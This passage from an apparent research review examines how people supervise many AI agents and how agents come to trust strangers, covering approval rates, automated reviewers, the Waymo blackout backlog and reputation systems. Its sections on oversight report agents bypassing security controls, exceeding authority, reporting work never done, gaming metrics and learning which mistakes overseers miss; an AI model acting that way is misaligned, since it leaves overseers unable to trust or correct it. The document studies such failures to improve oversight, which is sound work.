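Teams still helped, though least where the single agent performed best. But the formula Kim and colleagues had derived for choosing a team gave the hybrid design for all three models, and that design was never the best.

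These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and each attempt in the main tests averaged only 4,800 tokens of reasoning, whereas the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked for days. Their success fits Kim's finding about work that can be divided, but it doesn't show whether a single agent with the same budget would have done as well. When time is short, a team can be worth using even if it is no more accurate, because its members work in parallel.

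### Which views the results favour

The results give some support for passing control between people and agents, provided that the agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Sending difficult cases to people worked when the agent's confidence was informative, but added almost nothing otherwise. Horvitz's rule also depends on the agent's confidence being informative.

The evidence on conversation supports the team view, as does, more tentatively, the link with divided work. One-way advice can also help a pair outperform its better member, as it did with the bird images. But people who could question the AI improved even on problems it couldn't solve alone. In the one-way experiment that Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed, people did worse wherever the AI was wrong.

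When the AI was better at a task, giving a person the final decision usually made the result worse than the AI's own, which weakens the case for keeping people in command on grounds of accuracy. Supporters of that view can still appeal to legitimacy and accountability, which these experiments didn't measure. They could also keep people in charge but collect their judgements before they see the AI's.

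The results also do not show that agents organise themselves better than a coordinator would, since Kim's centralised and decentralised teams were almost equally successful. None of these studies compared explicit commitments with informal agreements or tested whether payments would attract the right participants.

To decide between the views, researchers could randomly assign groups to do the same tasks, all using one current model. Some people and some agents would work alone. Other people would receive advice from the agent, judge independently of it with a tie-breaker for disagreements, talk with it, or do a fixed part of the work. Teams of agents would get the same computing budget as the single agent. Half the tasks should be easy to divide and half should be hard to divide, to test whether dividing the work causes the gains or is just more common on tasks that suit it.

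The experiment should also replace a participant halfway through some of the tasks. The teams in these studies kept the same members throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much of a gain remains when a volunteer leaves and a stranger's agent takes over.

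## Can people supervise agents that are faster and more numerous than they are?

Most experiments on people working with AI give a person one case at a time, but a supervisor may have to watch many agents at once, for months, and step in when one goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people are poorly suited to this kind of job. It describes industrial plants where machines had taken over routine control and operators watched for trouble. People lose skills they don't practise, and they can't pay close attention for long to a process in which almost nothing happens. The better the automation, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

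### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this irony to AI agents and puts it more strongly: "Oversight degrades the overseer."

The studies Mitchell and colleagues cite support parts of the claim. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes, or code is correct if it passes its tests. Other studies link prolonged use of AI with weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues treat this finding as initial evidence.

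The claim is about people who oversee agents, but much of this research is about people who use AI. Users of a coding agent do both, so it is reasonable to apply the findings to supervisors. But a supervisor who is properly trained and still does the work by hand some days might keep the skill. Loss of skill is also a different problem from tiredness, because a night's sleep doesn't restore it.

Mitchell and colleagues also infer that poor oversight could make itself worse. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these would make the next reviewer less careful. Agents might also learn which mistakes their overseers never check for. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and reports no case of it. A developer could look for it by training one copy of a model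 on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones.

### How many agents one person can serve

Even a fully alert person has limited time. Suppose an agent works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of a person's attention. In those nine minutes the person can serve nine other agents, so one person can keep ten busy:

number of agents = time alone / attention needed + 1

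Robotics researchers call this number the *fan-out*. It is an upper limit because it holds only if requests arrive evenly. If all ten agents ask at the same moment, the last one waits nine minutes and the average wait is four and a half.

Ordinary variation in these times also causes delays. If both times follow exponential distributions with the same averages, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with ten agents, even though the person is idle about a sixth of the time. With five agents, the average wait falls to about half a minute. An organisation that needs quick answers therefore has to accept that its supervisors will often be idle.

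One person can clear a single burst of ten requests in ten minutes. A lasting disturbance is worse, because the agents also ask more often. If each agent can work alone for only two minutes, one person can supervise three agents instead of ten. A person with ten agents can't catch up, and each agent spends seven minutes of every ten waiting. The act-ask-wait rule counts the burden a question places on the person who answers it, but not the delay to every agent behind it in the queue.

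Faster agents lower the limit too if a person must review everything they produce. If an agent does nine minutes' work in 54 seconds but still needs a minute of review, one person can't keep even two such agents busy. Longer runs between reviews help only if review time grows more slowly than the run. If checking always takes a tenth as long as the run, the limit is 11 agents whether the runs last ten minutes or ten hours.

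### The San Francisco power cut

Many agents can need help at once for the same reason, as Waymo's driverless taxis did on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

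Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that some signals were dark by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 17:00 the requests rose well above their usual number, and at about 17:55 Waymo suspended its service. In all, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

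People who needed the cars moved also had to queue. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, so stopping new rides didn't quickly clear the streets.

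Waymo's account supports the prediction that a shared cause can make requests arrive together and overwhelm the people who answer them. It doesn't show how large the surge was, because the company gave the regulator no request count or waiting times. It also doesn't explain why the trouble began hours after the first signals failed. More signals may have failed by then, or heavier traffic may have made the crossings harder to judge.

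Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. If all the cars were on the road and each request took 30 seconds, the assistants could keep up only if each car averaged at least 21 minutes between requests. Outsiders can't check whether the cars go that long without help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven companies answered a US senator's questions, but none disclosed how often its assistants intervene. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo also declined at a city hearing in March to disclose how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would add capacity.

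Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution. An unnecessary request does little harm when there are only a few cars, but with hundreds in one city, the requests helped to block the streets.

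More assistants would have helped, but Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send. It can now mark a district as blacked out, which gives every car there enough context to send fewer questions. It also has an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In the rescue, ten drones that meet the same smoke should likewise send the coordinator one question, not ten, though one wrong answer could then misdirect all ten.

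Answering each robotaxi's request separately can also be the wrong kind of help. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the cars instead of watching them continuously. This spares the assistants long hours of looking for rare faults, but they can't correct a car that doesn't request help. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car could make either mistake without registering enough uncertainty to request help.

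### What users of coding agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often. Counting a turn as the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops, they interrupted in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

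Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but someone who approves nothing in advance also has more reason to interrupt. The figures compare newer and older accounts, so part of the difference may arise because people who keep using the product differ from those who stop.

People don't always interrupt an agent because they have caught an error, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, people already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself assigned these reasons, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying conversations by hand.

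Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it sought approval for an action. These questions let one person supervise more agents, because nobody has to watch each one. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask at the wrong moments, and Anthropic's count of questions doesn't include the times Claude should have asked but didn't.

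### Failures that people don't notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied cases in which an agent carries out a task in a way that its user didn't want or expect. The team, from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described such failures and sorted the failures into 23 types in seven groups:

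| Group | Types | What it might look like in the rescue | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 3 | A drone keeps circling a street it has already searched | 29.0% |
| Following instructions and plans | 4 | An agent changes a route that the coordinator approved | 26.8% |
| False accounts | 4 | An agent reports a phone call it never made | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | 6 | An agent diverts an ambulance without asking | 15.7% |
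| Social behaviour | 4 | An agent agrees with a coordinator who is wrong | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | 1 | An agent sends a resident's medical details to a volunteer | 2.5% |
| Gaming the measure | 1 | An agent marks calls as resolved to improve its figures | 1.9% |

The last column covers only failures that people chose to post about, often because they were unusual, costly or infuriating. To estimate how common the failures are, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked whether they had experienced each kind of failure. The rankings by posts and by experience were almost uncorrelated (0.03). For example, giving in to the user despite contrary evidence made up only 1.4 per cent of the reported failures, but 15 of the 17 people who judged that type had experienced it.

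Unaided memory was no better. Before seeing the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure, and together they named 14 of the 23 types. The scenario answers probably miss some failures too, because people can report only what they noticed. For example, five of 17 said an agent had bypassed a security control, but the same may have happened to some of the other 12 without their knowing.

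The users also rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the more severe types to be harder to notice (severity and ease of noticing had a correlation of -0.61). Types rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, acting on something important without asking, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. Only 14 to 17 people judged each type, and nearly half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure, so the ratings are evidence of what people expect rather than a measurement of what they miss. People may also have rated some failures as severe because they thought nobody would see them. If their expectations were right, an organisation that relies on complaints will tend to hear less about the more severe failures.

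### Approving every action

A person can't overlook an action that needs their approval, but they can approve it without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. An automated reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

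| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the person to the automated reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, because people caught only 5 per cent of what the software missed. People were therefore weak as a second check as well as a first.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files. The commands were also obviously dangerous. The study didn't test commands that look ordinary but are wrong for a particular user, such as deleting an old folder they still need, and users have an advantage in spotting those. Anthropic makes the product and ran the study, and Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wanted more independent confirmation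 of its security claims. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that asking people to approve every action looks like a poor safeguard against obvious dangers.

Approval also has to be binding. GitHub (2026) lets agents that manage a project's list of issues hold uncertain changes for a person to review, but warns that this is "not a security control". An agent with permission to change the list can bypass the review.

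### Automated review

Automated reviewers work at the agents' speed, and in Anthropic's test their performance stayed level however long the session lasted. Developers of coding agents have adopted them quickly. OpenAI uses a separate agent to judge each request by its coding agent, Codex, to act outside a restricted area of the user's computer. Gomes and McPeak, of the software company Cursor, report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that their reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines and that about 7 per cent of chats lead to an interruption. The reviewer therefore seldom interrupts people, but these figures don't measure how many harmful actions it lets through.

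Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Willison notes that the reviewer in the experiment still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. An agent can also try a bad action more than once, and if it runs on a similar model to the reviewer, both may miss the same dangers.

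When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. People then have to judge an unusually difficult session after hours of judging almost nothing, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. Automated review saves people's attention, but someone still has to decide how they will stay in practice at judging actions themselves.

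### Sampling, and choosing what to check

An organisation can also have people check only some of the work. If they inspect a random 5 per cent of actions and recognise every fault they see, they have a 95 per cent chance of missing any single bad action, but a 90 per cent chance of catching a fault that recurs 45 times. If they recognise only 13.6 per cent of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, the fault must recur about 340 times for them to have the same chance of catching it. Inspectors with fewer cases and more time would presumably recognise more.

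Random sampling is therefore useful for estimating error rates and finding repeated faults, such as a drone that always misreads flat roofs. It can't protect against rare actions that do lasting damage the first time, so people need to approve each of those in advance. This may be manageable if software can identify them reliably, because in its usage study Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents to be irreversible.

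GitHub's system instead sends people the changes the agent is least confident about. This works only if confidence falls when errors become more likely, and the evidence from combining people with AI was mixed on that. It also lets confident mistakes through without review. A sensible system would have people review every irreversible action, the uncertain cases and a small random sample of everything else. The random sample would show how often the selection misses mistakes.

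### Pauses and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, such as requiring reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their mind. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs of this kind on people choosing healthier ingredients with an AI's help. Compared with simply showing the AI's explanation, the pauses made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People liked the most effective designs least, so companies competing for users may be reluctant to adopt them.

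The timing of a pause probably matters as much as its length. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan gives them something they can judge, although they may reject one because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. In the rescue, a coordinator could review a search plan for a whole district before the drones leave, then approve only departures from it. Pauses also take time from a person who may have nine other agents waiting. If each request takes two minutes instead of one, the limit in the worked example falls from ten agents to five.

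Rotating reviewers addresses fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At airports in the European Union, staff who examine X-ray images of bags must take a break after 20 minutes for the same reason. But rotation alone would probably do little, since reviewers as fresh as those at the start of Anthropic's sessions would still approve about five dangerous commands in six. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click without reading get through requests faster and so are more likely to reach 50.

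Changing supervisors during continuous work takes time, because the new supervisor has to find out what each agent is doing and why. Handovers would be especially hard in a rescue where half the agents belong to other organisations. Rotating people between supervising and doing the work by hand is meant to preserve their skill. A coordinator who plans one search a week without agents should recognise a bad plan from them more easily.

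### How to tell whether oversight catches the errors that matter

An organisation can better judge whether its people can supervise agents by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Counts of approvals or interruptions are not enough, because they leave out the errors that nobody saw. Airport security plants errors by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same for agents. The planted errors should appear in the supervisors' normal work and never take effect. Some should be easy to see, and others should resemble the failures that Mittal's users thought severe and hard to notice, such as a convincing report of a search that never took place.

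The organisation should count serious errors separately, because a supervisor who catches 95 of 100 minor errors and none of five serious ones still has an overall catch rate of 90 per cent. It should also record how often people stop harmless actions, and whether they catch each error before it would have done damage. EU law will require makers of high-risk systems to enable effective oversight, and these figures would be better evidence of that oversight than a log of approvals.

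To compare the remedies, researchers could randomly assign supervisors to approve everything, check a sample, handle only what an automated reviewer refers to them, or work with added pauses or shorter shifts. Each arrangement should get the same total hours of human attention, and the trial should last months so that any loss of skill has time to appear. Planted errors cover only the kinds of failure someone has thought of, so independent investigators should also examine a random sample of the actions that passed.

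At least one session should imitate the San Francisco power cut. Halfway through, every agent would meet the same obstacle and ask for help within a few minutes, with several serious errors mixed in among the routine requests. The researchers could measure how long the urgent cases waited and how many errors people approved while trying to clear the queue.

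## How can participants decide whom to trust when anyone may join?

An organisation can learn over some months how far to rely on its own agents by planting errors in their work. A rescue coordinator may have ten minutes to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar agent that offers to survey the streets around the school on behalf of a volunteer group she has never heard of.

She needs to know whether the group can do the survey, whether it means to do it honestly, and whether it is who it claims to be. Evidence on one of these points helps little with the others. A skilled drone pilot might be a thief looking for empty houses, and a certificate that proves the group's name doesn't prove that its batteries hold a charge.

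### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people come to rely on machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that may follow, but an operator can trust a controller and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

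Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators can also trust automation too little and fail to use it, which is called disuse. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

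Trust that matches an agent's average reliability can still be of little use. Suppose a drone recognises people correctly 95 per cent of the time in daylight and 50 per cent at dusk, or 80 per cent overall. A coordinator who trusts it 80 per cent at all hours will check its results too often by day and too rarely at dusk. The coordinator's trust lacks *specificity*, Lee and See's term for how closely trust adjusts to the particular function and moment.

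Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had. Performance is mostly evidence of ability, and purpose is mostly evidence of intention. They cite research on close relationships in which trust based on a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. In an open system, strangers can usually judge only performance, because owners keep their agents' workings and their own motives private.

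### Explanations and displays of confidence

An agent could try to help people decide when to trust it by explaining its answers or stating how sure it is. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's advice. When people were shown the AI's confidence, they followed its advice more often where it was confident, but their predictions were no more accurate overall. Explanations of individual predictions did not help people match their trust to the AI's reliability.

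In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI when people solved difficult mazes, because tracing a proposed route took much less effort than finding one. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people overestimated how often a language model was right, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without improving the answers. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy.

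The advisers in these experiments weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a dishonest agent can write a fluent explanation and claim to be 99 per cent sure. Among strangers, an explanation is therefore useful to the extent that the recipient can check it, and a stated confidence is useful only if someone has checked the agent's earlier claims against what happened.

### Reputation by counting

The simplest record of this sort counts good and bad dealings. After *m* good and *n* bad ones, the estimated probability that the next will be good is

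(*m* + 1) / (*m* + *n* + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming, before any dealings, that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, use this estimate in a trust model for systems whose agents belong to different organisations. They pair it with a measure of confidence, the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen distance of the estimate. With a distance of 0.1, the results are:

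| Record | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.79 | 99% |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.75 | 58% |
| No dealings | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 good, 4 bad | 0.29 | 43% |

The last two rows show a weakness. A participant with one good and four bad dealings can raise its estimate from 0.29 to 0.5 by leaving and returning under a new name.

### Using other participants' reports

When an agent's confidence is too low, TRAVOS has it ask others about the stranger and add their counts to its own. This works if the witnesses are honest and the stranger treats everyone alike, but a rival may lie, and a supplier may serve a big customer better than a small one.

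TRAVOS therefore checks each witness against later events. Suppose a witness's counts give the stranger an estimate of 0.75. The agent looks up the earlier occasions on which this witness gave a similar figure, between 0.6 and 0.8, and counts how the agent's own dealings then turned out. From those counts it calculates the probability that the true success rate after such reports really lies between 0.6 and 0.8. It then moves the report towards 0.5 in proportion:

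| Dealings that followed similar reports | Probability that such reports are accurate | A report of 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 good, 5 bad | 67% | 0.67 |
| None yet | 20% | 0.55 |
| 3 good, 7 bad | 3% | 0.51 |

The method also counts the report as fewer dealings than the witness claims. Without this step, a witness could outweigh everyone else by claiming vast experience. Teacy and colleagues show how a well-documented estimate of 0.66 falls to 0.51 when someone adds a report of about 5,000 good and 5,000 bad dealings.

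In simulations with 20 witnesses, agents using TRAVOS did better than agents that assigned everybody a trust value of 0.5, even when half the witnesses lied as misleadingly as they could, but they did worse when all 20 lied. Learning who lies also takes time. With half the witnesses lying and only ten earlier dealings with each, agents that combined reports with their own experience were for a while less accurate than agents that ignored the reports.

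*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) adds two kinds of evidence to direct experience and witness reports. An agent also uses rules about roles (such as "government sellers usually deliver what they promise") and references that a stranger carries from past partners. References are the quickest evidence to obtain, which matters to an agent that has just arrived and knows nobody, but they are biased in the stranger's favour because the stranger chooses which ones to show. FIRE gives recent ratings more weight than old ones.

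In a simulated market with up to ten consumers joining and ten leaving each round, agents using FIRE gained about 40 per cent more than agents using SPORAS, an earlier system that kept one central score per user. All the agents in that test reported honestly. A follow-up paper, *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports* (2005), added a way to detect inaccurate witnesses and then rely on them less.

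### Inventing witnesses

Discounting a liar's reports works only while the liar keeps the same name. A new witness has no history of false reports, so TRAVOS gives its reports a little weight. If a volunteer group with no record invents 20 witnesses, and each reports eight good dealings with the group and two bad, the formulas raise the group's estimated trustworthiness from 0.5 to about 0.65.

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named the trick of one participant posing as many and proved how hard it is to prevent. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, two strangers can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, each might have to solve a difficult computing puzzle within a minute. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants.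 Everyone must also receive the puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can solve them one after another and collect a new identity each time.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes things worse. If three vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Douceur adds that systems that seem to have no authority often depend on one that goes unnoticed. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that assign those addresses, and a change in how they do this can undermine the network. Having an authority doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must give each participant exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or face-to-face check, and must also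 find and cancel stolen identities.

### What honest newcomers pay

A system can remove the advantage of rejoining under a new name by treating newcomers badly. SPORAS gives new users the lowest possible score, so a cheat gains nothing by rejoining. But *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (2006), a longer account of FIRE, notes that this may discourage honest people from joining.

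The counting formula shows the size of the penalty. If newcomers start at 0.29, the same score as a participant with one good and four bad dealings, an honest newcomer needs 13 good dealings in a row to reach 0.75. It would need only two if it started at 0.5. A volunteer who can help only for the weekend may never reach 0.75.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a better rule could avoid this. In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

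Suppose established players always cheat a newcomer once and cooperate from then on. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 in the first round (2 instead of 1) but gives up 2 in the next (a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1). Cheating therefore leaves a player worse off unless they were probably about to leave anyway. Honest newcomers also lose 1 in their first round.

A gentler rule would be to welcome newcomers and distrust them only after an established player has misbehaved. This works in theory, but a single typing error or one person who enjoys causing trouble can trigger the distrust. Friedman and Resnick proved that when such mistakes or troublemakers are possible, even rarely, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than making newcomers accept poor treatment at first. An entry fee lets people trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out those for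 whom taking part is worth less than the fee. In the rescue, it would exclude many of the local residents the coordinator most wants.

### How language-model agents trust each other

In these models, agents follow a formula. Language-model agents instead form their own views of their partners. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured these views by how much the agents were willing to pay for checks.

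Four agents play a series of escape games. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers for the password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. It can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle or volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is a script whose mistakes Chen controls.

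Some models check far more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. Trust is measured by how much less the model with memory checks than the copy without it.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable teammate | After a failure in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at the scripted teammate, without memory and after the failure |
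|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24%, 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7%, 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3%, 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26%, 22% |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when the scripted teammate was always right. GPT-5.4 mini cut it a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. Sonnet checked just as little after the early failure as with a faultless teammate, so some of its drop may reflect familiarity with the game rather than trust.

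Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro direct their checks at the teammate that failed, while the two Claude models re-check the whole team, but the averages suggest a less clear division. After the failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about two checks a game on the teammates that hadn't failed, compared with 0.6 when everyone was reliable. For Opus the figure rose from about 1.2 to 1.6, and for Sonnet it didn't rise. The Claude models also directed more than half of their checks at a teammate once it had failed twice in a row. Two failures further apart had much less effect, even though the second was more recent than when the failures were consecutive.

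Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every version of the game, and 99 per cent of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. The game penalizes hesitation heavily, so the results don't show that trusting agents do better elsewhere. Each condition had only five or ten runs.

Recognising a reliable partner seems to be the easier part. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models used four peers' past answers to pick the most reliable peer. On one set of questions, most models picked correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. On a harder set, the smallest models picked correctly 40 to 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

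Deciding how to use that knowledge is harder. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated collaborations, with rules and costs fully stated so that the best choice at each of three stages could be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97 per cent of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62 per cent and Qwen3.8 27B in 57 per cent.

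The models often bought tests that cost more than they saved. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a trial of a junior source that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move was to accept a slightly higher cost to see how one partner performed alone. Claude Sonnet 5 did so once, though it readily paid for a formal audit in comparable scenarios. The researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities that their partners were reliable. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, so an accurate confidence display doesn't guarantee good decisions by either agents or people.

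### When the model behind the name changes

Past dealings predict future ones only if the participant stays much the same, which Teacy and colleagues say TRAVOS assumes. But an owner can replace an agent's underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name. Suppose an agent has 98 good dealings and no bad ones, so its estimated chance of success is 0.99, and its new model succeeds only half the time. After ten more dealings, five of them bad, the estimate is still 0.95.

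FIRE gives recent dealings more weight, which shortens the delay, but some failures still have to happen first. It would be better for the owner to announce the change and for others to treat the agent as partly new. The owner's record of keeping promises and reporting honestly is evidence of intention and can carry over, but the agent has to show again that it is able to do the work.

A software update may also change a partner's performance on only one type of job, as in one of Chu and Huang's scenarios. The same approach could help honest newcomers. If an unknown group's agent runs on a familiar model, participants could use that model's record to judge partly how able the agent is, but not what the group intends.

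All this depends on knowing which model an agent runs on, and an owner who has switched to a cheaper model has a reason not to disclose the switch.

### Identifiers, credentials and registries

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system, which could carry information such as its certifications and past incidents. The schemes now in use or under development are narrower:

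| Scheme | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card (A2A) | Who published the agent's description, and that nobody has altered it | Whether the agent can do what the card lists |
| Registry of MCP servers | That the publisher controls the account or web domain in the tool's name | Whether the tool is safe or works well |
| Signed web requests (a working group of the IETF) | Which operator's software sent a request | Whose instructions the software is following |
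| ERC-8004, a registry proposal for the Ethereum blockchain | A lasting identifier with public feedback attached | Whether the feedback comes from different parties |

Most of this concerns identity rather than quality of work. The longer account of FIRE noted the same limit in the access systems of its day, whose identity certificates protect a resource from strangers but can't show whether a stranger will do good work. ERC-8004 comes closest to a reputation system, but its designers acknowledge that fake clients could inflate an agent's reputation, as one would expect from Douceur's argument.

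Identity is still worth establishing first, because a record of conduct can't accumulate without a lasting name. With these schemes, the rescue coordinator could already check that an offer comes from the national mapping charity, but she would need other evidence to learn whether the charity's agent had ever mistaken a flat roof for a flooded street.

### The privacy objection

If every agent carries a permanent identifier that can be traced to its principal, anyone who collects the records can follow what that person buys, asks and reads. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to use their real names. In the rescue, an undocumented migrant might not report a trapped neighbour through an agent that reveals the migrant's identity.

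They reply that accountability requires a name that its holder can't replace, but not a real name. A certificate provider would give each person one anonymous identifier for each "arena", such as a group of related forums. Encryption would keep the identifier separate from the person's true identity. Someone expelled from one forum would stay expelled from the others in that arena, and nobody could connect the expulsion with their life elsewhere. Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame failures of accountability on disposable identities rather than anonymity, and suggest handing out one pseudonym per person at in-person gatherings. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues revived the idea as "personhood credentials", which would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are.

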